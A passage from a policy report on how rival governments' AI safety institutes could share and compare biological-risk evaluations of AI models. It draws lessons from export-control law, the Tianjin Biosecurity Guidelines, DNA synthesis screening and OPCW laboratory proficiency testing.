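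Methods and results can be hazardous too. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) points out that the techniques evaluators use to bring out a dangerous ability could help someone else do the same. A leaked result might also draw an attacker to an approach they had not thought promising.

Harmless questions also need protection, because if they get into a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers. Evaluators can add distinctive markers called "canary strings" to a published test to help detect this, but the Canadian institute warns that it is hard to keep anything public out of training data. Withholding a few questions may not help much either, because developers can generate similar training material from the published ones. The institute concludes that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of a test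 to reduce the risk substantially, and that they still disagree about how much.

One solution is to run the model where the test data is kept, so that evaluators don't have to share the data. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a new American programme that assesses models on hidden data in a closed environment. The programme starts with image analysis, so it does not yet address biological misuse.

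Contamination is the easier of the two problems to manage. Evaluators can show a harmless test to a foreign colleague who agrees not to pass it on, and publish it once they stop using it. But a working protocol for making a pathogen stays dangerous after evaluators retire the test containing it.

### Government and company secrets

A 2009 executive order lets American officials classify information about the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may then see it. If an institute used intelligence about what past weapons programmes found difficult, it might have to classify the test, the threat model, or even its explanation of why a score is worrying. Only an authorised official can declassify such a document, so the evaluators can't make it shareable by editing it themselves. They could write a second threat model from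 public sources, but it might leave out the step that made them design the test.

Outsiders often can't tell whether an institute is withholding findings because they are classified. When the British institute withheld its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, it gave no reason. It may have been protecting classified knowledge, dangerous details, the companies' secrets or something else, and each would call for a different response. Institutes could name the type of reason without revealing anything sensitive.

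Trade secrets are more negotiable because the company that owns them can agree to share them. Without that agreement, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for American officials to disclose company secrets they learn through their work, unless another law authorises it. Britain's AISI also has a practical reason for caution, since it depends on companies to volunteer their models. Thurnherr argues that companies could withhold information from an institute that mishandled their secrets or shared them too widely.

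Thurnherr would not share test results with the wider network of institutes before a model's release, when a leak could help the developer's competitors. After release, Thurnherr would consider sharing them case by case.

### Export controls and Chinese law

American export controls can apply to a conversation. Under *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, someone "releases" technology to a foreigner by discussing it, writing about it, or letting them inspect something that reveals it. If an American evaluator explains controlled technology to a visiting Chinese colleague in Boston, the explanation counts as an export to China.

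The rules cover only what an evaluator knows that counts as "technology", which here means, roughly, information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A correct and detailed answer about producing a toxin might qualify, but a test score or the number of questions almost certainly wouldn't.

The controls on a few subjects apply even to close allies. Under BIS's *§ 742.2 Proliferation of chemical and biological weapons*, exporting technology for producing or disposing of two toxins requires a licence for every destination, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Federal Register's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) identifies the toxins as ricin and saxitoxin. CAISI could therefore need a licence to send AISI some kinds of test answers, though the two institutes have tested models together.

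Most of the other American controls on pathogens, toxins and related technology follow lists agreed in the Australia Group, which had 43 members in 2023, according to BIS. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU belong to the group, but China does not. American and European evaluators therefore work under similar lists.

The export rules have a wide exception for public information. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, they don't cover unclassified technology once someone has made it available to the public with no restriction on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough, but circulating it within a private group isn't. The exception also covers a manuscript sent to foreign co-authors or reviewers, if the sender intends it to be public once a journal accepts it. American and Chinese evaluators should therefore have far fewer legal problems writing a methods paper together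 than swapping private tests.

Export rules could also affect how evaluators design a test. McCaslin and colleagues give an example in an invented company report. The company decides not to compare its model with human experts because the test contains controlled knowledge. It could recruit only "US persons" for the comparison and would need six to twelve months to get approvals. If this happened in practice, American and Chinese institutes could have expert baselines drawn from different populations, or no baselines at all.

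Complying with American rules doesn't exempt anyone from Chinese ones, which depend more on official judgement. The Data Security Law of 2021 imposes stricter controls on "important data", which regulators define broadly enough to include data whose leak could endanger national security or public health. An organisation must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China before sending such data abroad. Under rules from 2024, it need not apply for one on this ground unless the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that its data counts as important.

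China's revised state secrets law, also from 2024, requires government bodies to protect "work secrets" as well, which are matters that are not state secrets but whose release would have some adverse effect. A researcher at a state laboratory might therefore have to withhold a biology score that nobody has classified. Advance written approval to share a specified list of things would probably reassure that researcher, but redacting a few details wouldn't help much.

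### Fear of what a result reveals

The last reason for secrecy is that evaluations can reveal a country's strengths and weaknesses to rivals, even if the material is harmless and legal to send. A high score may show that a country's models are ahead, and a safeguard failure may show where they are vulnerable. If a government's test questions concentrate on one way of obtaining materials, a reader may also infer that the government thinks its controls there are weak.

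The White House reportedly wanted new American models tested in the United States before AISI saw them. This may be an example, although the exact motive isn't public. Thurnherr raises a similar concern that leaks could help rival states catch up with American and British developers. Redaction can't fix this when the score itself is sensitive. Testing models that anyone can download helps more, because a rival could measure those anyway.

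### Telling different readers different amounts

The Canadian institute asks evaluators to be as transparent as possible by default and to make specific exceptions, an approach it calls selective disclosure. Under this approach, the public should get enough to understand a result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and designated networks of evaluators, can see more under suitable controls. Developers may need everything, including the details of a successful attack, to fix the weakness.

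When evaluators can't publish a dangerous set of questions, the institute wants them to explain how they created and checked it, and to provide descriptive data and possibly some made-up examples. A reader could then learn that virologists wrote the questions, how many people reviewed each answer, and what share of the questions dealt with planning or troubleshooting. CAISI disclosed much less than this about its biology questions for GLM-5.2.

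Withholding test questions and answers protects the dangerous details and keeps the test useful for future evaluations, but readers cannot find bad questions themselves. They have to trust the evaluator that the answer key is right.

The approach also works less well between rivals. The institute's examples of trusted government bodies are the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which does not include China, so a Chinese evaluator would normally get only the public version. Thurnherr's scheme for sorting information has the same limitation, since it concerns what Britain and the United States should share with that network. Thurnherr would share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident by default, and decide about detailed methods case by case. American officials would probably refuse most requests from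 Beijing for detailed methods, but the material shared by default could go to China at little risk.

### Having someone else vouch for the details

STREAM lets a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report if an independent party, such as an AI safety institute, sees them and the report includes that party's statement. This third-party attestation can cover, for example, ways of getting round safeguards or evidence that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

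Developers can combine attestation with a redacted sample question. The sample in STREAM hides the pathogen, the genetic change and the laboratory steps, but gives the approximate length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty, which is at the 54th percentile. Readers can then judge roughly how demanding the test is without learning anything useful for an attack.

Attestation preserves secrecy and makes it harder for a company to invent or quietly change its evidence. How much it establishes depends on its wording. "We have received the full prompts" is much weaker than "we ran the prompts and got the same scores", and neither shows that the test measures what it is supposed to. An attestation used across borders should specify what the outside body examined, whether it repeated any of the work, and who paid it.

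Two tests are also hard to compare when a different body vouches for each. Suppose AISI confirms the details of an American company's test and a Chinese institution confirms the details of a Chinese company's test. Both statements may be accurate, but nobody can judge how similar the tests are because nobody has seen both.

### A body that both governments might trust

A single trusted body could examine both tests, or run them on the same models. Evaluators already do something comparable in chemistry, where laboratories analyse blind samples. The Canadian institute would let vetted recipients with a legitimate need see dangerous test data in limited cases. It also thinks members of the Network are well placed to hold test questions that nobody else sees.

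Controlled access preserves much more of the evidence than the other remedies. A body with access to both tests could notice that one has faulty answers, or that they require quite different skills. But each additional holder of a dangerous test could leak it, and everyone else must rely on the body's competence and honesty.

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have named a body it would trust with sensitive questions. China is unlikely to trust CAISI, which NIST (2026) describes as continuing to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, or the UK's AISI, which has close intelligence ties to the United States. Washington is unlikely to give sensitive questions to Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own models. A new UN agency would fit China's stated preferences better than President Trump's.

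Singapore's AI Safety Institute is perhaps the most plausible candidate. It has tested a model jointly with the American and British institutes, and Singapore is outside the Five Eyes and has working relations with both the United States and China. China might still object to the institute's membership of a network that excludes it, and the United States might worry about leaks. Both would more easily agree to a narrow role in which the institute ran unclassified questions on downloadable models. This would avoid using companies' unreleased models, and the two governments could leave out any question whose answer might need an export licence.

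Alternatively, the two governments could each appoint a reviewer to watch a neutral host run the tests, and both reviewers could sign a single statement. Neither government would have to rely wholly on the host. But the reviewers would need to see some of each other's questions, so this wouldn't suit the most dangerous questions.

### Using only public material

The working group convened by NTI and Concordia AI avoids the problem by discussing only lawfully public information. This approach lets evaluators start immediately, without choosing a trusted body. It also fits the American exception for published information, though members still have to follow their own countries' laws.

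A discussion limited to public sources can still be unsafe, because two experts who start from published papers could work out something new and dangerous together. NTI's ban on troubleshooting advice should reduce this risk. The drawback of using only public sources is that evaluators cannot discuss private tests.

### A constructed example: exchanging only the scores

Two institutes could go beyond public material by comparing results from private tests without showing each other the questions. In this invented example, an American and a Chinese institute each have a private test of 100 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. They download the same five open-weight models, agree on the settings, run their own tests and exchange only each model's percentage score. Both also know how the models did on a public maths test.

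| Model | American biology test | Chinese biology test | Public maths test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 71 | 88 |
| B | 55 | 58 | 81 |
| C | 48 | 63 | 79 |
| D | 41 | 44 | 60 |
| E | 30 | 39 | 52 |

The two biology tests give the same order except that B and C change places. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 for exact opposites to 1 for a perfect match:

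ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and n is the number of models. B and C each move by one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of them agreeing at least this well would be about 4% (5 of the 120 possible orders).

So the agreement is probably not luck. It is also a useful check on the set-up, because a broken prompt for model A would probably have moved that model down the Chinese institute's ranking. The disagreement over B and C means very little, because the gaps between them are seven points on one test and five on the other, and with 100 questions the standard error of each gap is about seven points. The Canadian institute makes the same point with a model that scores 83 out of 100, which has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%.

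But the maths test ranks the five models in the same order as the American biology test, so its correlation with the Chinese biology test is also 0.9. The simplest explanation is that some models are better at almost everything. The institutes have no evidence yet that their tests share anything more specific.

They could learn more by choosing models that are good at one thing and bad at another. Suppose they add model F, whose developer removed most virology from its training data. It scores 85 in maths, second only to A, but 33 on the American biology test and 41 on the Chinese one, fifth out of six on both. The correlation between the biology tests is now 0.94, while their correlations with maths fall to 0.66 and 0.60, which makes general ability a weaker explanation for the agreement between the biology tests.

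One unusual model is weak evidence, and there are other explanations. F may refuse questions about viruses, so both institutes should check its refusals. Both tests may also measure recall of virology facts, although their designers meant to test troubleshooting. Even if the tests measure the same ability, model A's scores of 62 on one and 71 on the other wouldn't show whether it could help anyone in a laboratory, or whether the two governments should respond in the same way.

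In a further exchange, the institutes could share which questions each model got right, identifying the questions only by number. With results from many more models, they could then check whether one underlying ability accounts for the answers to both tests, without revealing any questions. They would have to decide whether to publish any of this, because an attacker could use a public ranking to find the downloadable model that is best at virology. If they kept the scores private, they couldn't bring them to the NTI and Concordia AI group, and would need a separate agreement with each other.

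## Shared biosecurity rules: the Tianjin Guidelines and DNA synthesis screening

Chinese and American institutions have written biosecurity rules together before. They finished the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists in July 2021, while their governments were arguing about the origins of Covid-19, as the South China Morning Post noted. The guidelines are ten general principles, which were much easier to agree on than a method for testing AI models would be. The screening of DNA orders is a closer parallel to AI testing. Suppliers check what a customer wants made and who the customer is, and screeners have to compare tools from competing companies using test material that they can't fully publish.

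### From a Chinese proposal to an international text

The Tianjin Guidelines began as a code of conduct for biologists, which a biosafety research centre at Tianjin University drafted with support from China's foreign and science ministries, according to the university. China and Pakistan submitted the code to a conference of the Biological Weapons Convention in 2016.

Most of the redrafting came after January 2021. The Tianjin centre worked with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering. *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* describes "close liaison" with the US State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry. The State Department also supported the American side of the project, according to the Johns Hopkins center's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*.

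About 20 experts from several continents reviewed the drafts at two online workshops in April and May. IAP endorsed the guidelines on 7 July, about six months after the intensive work began. In September China sent them to the UN General Assembly with a letter that named Johns Hopkins as one of the guidelines' two developers.

The full text of the Tianjin Guidelines is in the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2021). It covers ethics, law, responsible conduct, research participants, research management, training, publication, public engagement, the role of institutions and international cooperation. Under the guidelines, scientists should consider biosecurity at every stage of their research, and their institutions should set up ways to assess and reduce the risks. Scientists and journals should also weigh the benefits of publishing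 a finding against the harm it might do.

### Why scientists could agree and states went no further

The Tianjin Guidelines were easier to agree on because they are general. They encourage scientists, institutions and governments to adopt "elements" of the guidelines, so a laboratory that holds a short discussion before a risky experiment and one that requires a formal review can both claim to follow them. They did not require anyone to disclose research or accept an inspection. The drafters could also draw on earlier texts, including the Hague Ethical Guidelines, which chemists wrote in 2015.

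The arrangement probably suited both governments too. China got an international text that developed from its own proposal and is named after a Chinese city. The Americans got a large say in the wording, and IAP's endorsement made it harder to dismiss the guidelines as one country's project.

In *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022), China and Pakistan, with Brazil as co-sponsor, asked members of the Biological Weapons Convention to endorse the guidelines and report on their spread. They proposed only voluntary adoption, so the guidelines would not have been binding even if every member had agreed.

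The treaty's members did not endorse the Tianjin Guidelines. They decide by consensus, and in December 2022 they failed to agree on a final declaration. The decisions they did adopt, in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022), don't mention the guidelines. China's Foreign Ministry said afterwards that the guidelines had received wide support, according to CGTN (2022), a Chinese state broadcaster. That may well be true. A single government can block a declaration over an unrelated issue, and there is no public sign that any government rejected the guidelines.

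A binding version would also need much more precise wording, because a court could hardly decide whether a scientist had struck the right "balance" in publishing a paper.

There is little evidence that the Tianjin Guidelines are being used. IAP and an international union of biochemists circulated them to their members. Xue's *Developing Biosecurity Education for Life Science Researchers* reports that Tianjin University offered biosafety courses for 1,200 students. INHR's 2025 recommendations on AI and biology cite the guidelines as a precedent for codes of conduct. But there seems to be no published study of whether any laboratory has changed its practices because of them.

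AI evaluators could copy the procedure. NTI and Concordia AI, which are in much the same position as Johns Hopkins and Tianjin University were, could draft a reporting template, keep the US and Chinese governments informed, and ask an international scientific body to endorse it. The Tianjin experience suggests this could take months rather than years once the two organizations start drafting together.

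The guidelines' content is a much poorer model. A principle such as "evaluators should describe their methods" would win support just as easily, but it would not have made OpenAI's and SecureBio's virology scores comparable. The government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have already agreed on several principles like it.

### How a supplier checks an order

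To order a piece of DNA, a customer sends the supplier a text file of the sequence. The supplier's software compares stretches of that sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under the 2024 US framework, suppliers checked each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. The framework that replaced it in November 2026 covers every order of 50 nucleotides or more.

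A lower minimum length for screening makes it harder to avoid screening by ordering a gene in small pieces. It also tends to produce more false alarms, because harmless organisms are more likely to share a short stretch of DNA with a dangerous one than a long stretch.

The supplier also checks who is ordering, whether they belong to a real institution, and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. It then fills the order, delays it while asking questions, or refuses it.

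A hypothetical example shows why the second check matters. Suppose a supplier gets 100,000 orders, of which 10 are dangerous. Its software catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 1% of the harmless orders, or about 1,000. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged orders is then dangerous, and the supplier needs to know about the customers to tell which ones are. Overall accuracy is useless here because software that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time. A fair comparison of two tools needs separate figures for the dangerous orders they miss and the harmless ones they flag.

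### From an industry protocol to common tests

Chemists showed in 2002 that they could make poliovirus from its published sequence. Private groups developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s for companies to use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In 2009 several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol for screening both sequences and customers. The Chinese company BGI joined in 2017, and GenScript, another large supplier with Chinese roots, is a member. Chinese and American competitors have therefore worked under one screening protocol for years without a treaty.

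In 2024, ISO published ISO 20688-2, an international standard for the production and quality of synthetic genes that includes requirements for biosecurity screening. ISO's members are national standards bodies, including those of China, the United States and the United Kingdom, so a supplier in Shenzhen can adopt its standards without appearing to accept American rules.

Small suppliers may lack the money or staff to build good screening software. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva that grew out of NTI's work, gives away a basic tool called the Common Mechanism. Chinese companies and experts have worked with IBBIS, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics.

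A company can follow a screening protocol and still use software that misses dangerous sequences. NIST has therefore worked with toolmakers on shared sets of test sequences, which let them compare several tools on the same orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends that American policy build on NIST's benchmarks and align with ISO standards.

The best-known comparison, published in *Science* in October 2025, tested whether screening software could still recognise the sequences of proteins that AI had redesigned. The software missed some of them. According to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, the screening companies shipped fixes before the paper came out. The researchers ran the tests entirely on computers, so they did not establish that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. They left the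 most sensitive data with IBBIS, which vets people who ask to see it.

### What the four jurisdictions require

The United States adopted its current DNA synthesis screening policy on 5 November 2026. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both the software and the suppliers for weaknesses. The policy also requires benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, to refuse jobs that verified software has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline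 use.

A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it does not apply to privately funded buyers.

Two bills in Congress could close that gap. S. 3741, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers. It would cover every supplier selling to American customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. H.R. 10197, introduced in the House in August, also addresses DNA synthesis security. NTI wants lawmakers to merge the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

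China has no national requirement to screen DNA synthesis orders, although according to ChinaTalk, parts of its Biosecurity Law could support one. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, but this share of companies is a poor guide to how much DNA they make. Companies with roughly 80% of the world's capacity already screen voluntarily, including some of the largest Chinese ones. The main worry is the many small suppliers, in China and elsewhere, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't screen.

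The British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 in a draft Biotech Act, which needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

American rules may affect foreign suppliers before their own governments act. Hopkins suggests that conditions on access to the American market could spread screening more effectively than diplomacy. CSET makes the same argument about the EU's Code of Practice for AI. The argument may be stronger for DNA, because a Chinese supplier that wants to sell to American universities will have a clear commercial reason to get certified.

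### How far the comparison with AI evaluation holds

Evaluators can run two DNA synthesis screening tools on the same sequence file and compare whether each flags it, without first having to find the right prompt. An AI model's score, by contrast, depends heavily on the evaluators' setup.

DNA synthesis screening is most comparable to AI safeguards. Like DNA screening, a classifier that screens chatbot requests has to pass or block each one, and it can make the same two kinds of error: passing a harmful request or blocking a harmless one. Institutes could send the same requests to several AI services and report the two kinds of error separately. But a virology test score measures ability, which has no equivalent in DNA screening.

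Everyone agrees that a screening tool has failed if it passes an order for a smallpox gene from an unknown customer. Screeners started with such cases because governments already had lists of dangerous pathogens. AI evaluators have no equivalent for capability, since they haven't agreed on what score would be alarming.

Even for DNA, agreement is weaker on sequences that don't resemble any on a list. Less than two weeks before American suppliers were due to start catching sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance was still missing. The November policy makes NIST responsible for deciding which sequences count as dangerous. AI evaluators in the four jurisdictions have no body that they would all trust to make such decisions, but they could start with a short list, as the DNA screeners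 did, in their case of requests that every public AI service should refuse.

AI biological evaluation and DNA synthesis screening both need to keep part of their test sets secret. Screeners also have a reason to withhold some results, because a public ranking of suppliers would show attackers where to order. Sentinel Bio, an American non-profit that works on DNA security, wants policies and public reports to leave attackers unsure which suppliers are careless (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

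This secrecy protects DNA suppliers better than hiding test scores would protect AI models. An attacker has to place orders to find a careless supplier, and any order may be reported to the police. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can test its refusals in private as often as they like.

Flaws are also easier to fix in DNA screening software than in AI models. The screening companies could patch their software before the *Science* study made the weakness public. An AI company can do the same for a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. AI evaluators can therefore adopt the practice of warning companies before publishing for closed models, but for open models only if they test before release.

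A DNA supplier that skips screening saves money and can undercut competitors that screen. Partly for this reason, major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole market. AI companies face a similar problem when strict safeguards annoy legitimate users or thorough testing delays a release.

The United States encourages DNA synthesis screening by attaching conditions to public money. Governments could similarly buy AI services only from developers that report their biological evaluations in an agreed form. This would work less well for open models, because users can download them without buying anything.

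### A subject for the US–China talks

ChinaTalk argues that the United States and China should discuss DNA screening in their AI talks because it is narrow, is fairly easy to verify and would cost AI developers almost nothing, since DNA suppliers would do the work. It also argues that China has a particular interest in screening because so many of its AI models are open, which makes their built-in safeguards easier to remove.

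Under the proposal, each country protects itself by adopting screening rules at home, and can then show the other what it has done. ChinaTalk calls this "demonstrated cooperation". It differs from arms control, where a country that keeps its promise can end up weaker if its rival cheats. The reasoning behind screening also applies to AI evaluations, because a government that tests its own companies' models for biological risk benefits even if the other government does no such testing.

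The strongest doubts about screening are over how long it will remain effective. Joshua and colleagues support screening but accept that researchers can now assemble genomes from short pieces of DNA, so screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough. They also warn that AI agents may be able to defeat many current screening procedures unless companies update them. SecureBio already tests AI models for this ability, and its results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the worry is reasonable.

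Verification could also be more awkward than ChinaTalk expects. The obvious way to check a supplier is to send it a disguised order for something dangerous and see whether it catches the order. If an American agency did this to a Chinese company without warning, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect an attempt to obtain a pathogen. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on harmless test sequences, who could place the orders, and whom to contact when a supplier flagged one.

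## Comparable laboratories under the weapons conventions

Rival governments already let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) test their laboratories with disguised samples. The OPCW oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997. When its inspectors collect soil or water after a suspected attack, they need findings that governments will accept even while accusing each other of breaking the treaty. The OPCW therefore gives laboratories in the United States, China, Russia, Iran and many other countries the same practical test, and sends real samples only to those that keep passing.

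Biology has a much weaker version of this system, and AI evaluation has none.

### How the chemistry exam works

The exam is a proficiency test, in which laboratories analyse the same prepared samples and the organiser grades them on the results. The OPCW shares the work between countries. For the test that ran from October 2025 to March 2026, a South Korean defence laboratory helped prepare the samples and a Spanish one helped evaluate the results. British government scientists who helped prepare an earlier test had to simulate the investigation of a suspected release and spent months checking the samples, according to Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*.

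Participants have 15 days after opening the samples to report what they found. Forensic's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* reports that there are six samples. This fits a conference presentation by Atas, in which each laboratory receives two sets, each containing a sample, a "matrix blank" and a control. The matrix blank is the same soil, water or other material without the added chemicals. It helps a laboratory distinguish what the organiser added from what was already there.

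The latest test had seven added chemicals, which OPCW (2026) lists along with every laboratory's grade. None was itself a chemical weapon, but one was thiodiglycol, which forms when mustard gas breaks down. Of the 25 regular participants, 12 identified all seven with good enough data and got an A. Eight got a B for identifying six, three got a C for identifying more than they missed, and two got a D for identifying fewer than half.

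A laboratory gets no credit for correctly identifying a chemical unless its data support the identification well enough. Hungary's military laboratory identified all seven chemicals but got a D because its data did not adequately support any of them. Five of the eight laboratories with a B missed an A because of weak data on the same chemical.

The participants discuss the preliminary results with the OPCW, then have two weeks to comment and say whether they accept their grades. A laboratory that made an error must explain the cause and what it has done about it before it can take the next test.

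### Earning and losing designation

A laboratory must be a "designated laboratory" to receive real samples. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out the conditions. The laboratory must be accredited to an international quality standard, have taken part in at least three of the last five tests, and have scored three As, or two As and a B, in its last three consecutive tests. It must normally take a test every calendar year.

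Requiring good results on three tests makes it harder to qualify by luck. In a hypothetical example, a mediocre laboratory has a 50% chance of an A and a 30% chance of a B on any test. It would get at least a B on a single test 80% of the time but meet the three-test rule only 35% of the time. A strong laboratory with a 90% chance of an A and an 8% chance of a B would meet the rule about 92% of the time.

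A designated laboratory that does badly may face suspension or lose its status altogether, and in either case it gets no more real samples. This does happen. In August 2024, OPCW (2024) counted 30 designated laboratories in 25 countries, one of them suspended. By March 2026 there were 29 in 24 countries, with four suspended. The four jurisdictions had 14 of the 29:

| Jurisdiction | Designated laboratories | Last three ratings, oldest first |
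|---|---|---|
| United States | The US Army's DEVCOM Chemical Biological Center | A, A, A |
| United States | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | B, A, A |
| China | Research Institute of Chemical Defence | A, A, A |
| China | Academy of Military Medical Sciences | A, A, A |
| United Kingdom | Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Porton Down | B, A, A |
| European Union | One each in Finland, France, the Netherlands and Sweden | A, A, A |
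| European Union | One each in Belgium, Germany and Spain | A, B, A |
| European Union | One in Poland | A, A, C |
| European Union | One in Romania | D, C, B |

Judging by their ratings, the Polish and Romanian laboratories appear to be two of the four suspended. Many of the laboratories, including both of China's, belong to armed forces or defence ministries, so secretive institutions can evidently take part. They have to show how well they analyse a prepared sample, but they do not have to disclose their other work.

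The OPCW also helps newcomers. According to its *Designated Laboratories*, a laboratory in any member state can start with an easier competency test and exchange staff with an experienced partner. The OPCW designates laboratories for biomedical samples separately, with their own proficiency tests. In 2025, a French laboratory helped prepare those samples and a Dutch one helped evaluate the results (OPCW, 2025).

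### Checking honesty as well as skill

Good grades show that a laboratory can do the work, but not that it would report honestly if the evidence pointed to its own government. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that inspectors send off-site, so a dishonest laboratory would risk being contradicted by another. The OPCW chooses the laboratories and doesn't publicly disclose which ones it used.

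In August 2025, for example, a sample from an undeclared site in Syria tested positive for a chemical warfare agent. Inspectors returned in January 2026 and took four more samples. The OPCW planned to have designated laboratories analyse them (OPCW, 2026).

Designating laboratories does not make a government accept an unwelcome result. After the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, England, designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister then claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW replied that its own laboratory had put a precursor of BZ in a control sample to check the analysts' work. Russia still denied responsibility. In October 2026 Britain again accused Russia of repeatedly using Novichok nerve agents, in the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Both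 of Russia's designated laboratories have only A grades on the OPCW's March list.

### Why biology has no equivalent

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate and no designated laboratories, partly because violations are hard to prove. Anthrax bacteria live naturally in some soils, so finding them there is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than finding a nerve agent, which is hard to explain innocently. A weapons programme could also destroy its stocks before an inspection and regrow them later from a tiny sample.

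From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant facilities and accept visits and investigations, with a new organisation to run the system. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not reliably catch cheats, would put companies' secrets and national security information at risk, and could weaken export controls. The talks collapsed, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that discussion of verification has been largely stagnant since.

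These objections would apply to many proposals for inspecting AI developers, and Lewis doubts, for related reasons, that a treaty on AI and biological weapons could work. The objections apply much less to proficiency testing, because an organiser who sends out prepared samples doesn't need to inspect anyone's facilities.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) urged the treaty's members to use the political opening and worry less about the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* was more sceptical.

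Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* sensibly argues that AI cannot create inspections that the convention's members have not agreed to, but could help them collect, compare and interpret the information they already have. For example, it might flag a country's declaration that doesn't match its scientists' publications. Before members could trust the system, they would need a shared evaluation to agree on how often it missed something or raised a false alarm.

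It is unclear how far the United States has taken the idea. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), an account of the treaty talks in Geneva in August, describes several compromises on verification but does not mention an AI system.

### What the treaty talks had reached by December 2026

The talks take place in a working group that the treaty's members set up in 2022 and that must report to their next review conference in 2027. The group covers seven subjects, including verification and scientific developments, and decides by consensus. Its chair circulated a draft final report before the December 2025 session (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025), but the group did not adopt a final report at that session, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). It made only modest progress at a further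 session the following February.

By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the report's text. The group is still further from a verification system than that figure suggests, because the nearly finished passages on verification cover possible topics for future discussions and do not set up any inspections. Agreement on individual paragraphs is also provisional, so if the whole report fails, no government has to stand by the parts it accepted.

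The remaining disputes are familiar. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the verification text. The United States also proposed deleting a reference to the Tianjin Guidelines, a project the State Department had once backed. China had earlier wanted the group to "endorse" the guidelines and said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Governments can apparently disagree even over a voluntary text once they have to adopt it.

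Work on a scientific advisory mechanism has gone better. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress on how often the mechanism would report to governments, though countries remain divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. The mechanism would not test laboratories or models, but it could eventually give AI evaluators a way to brief all the treaty's members together.

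The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about an agreement but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding".

### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

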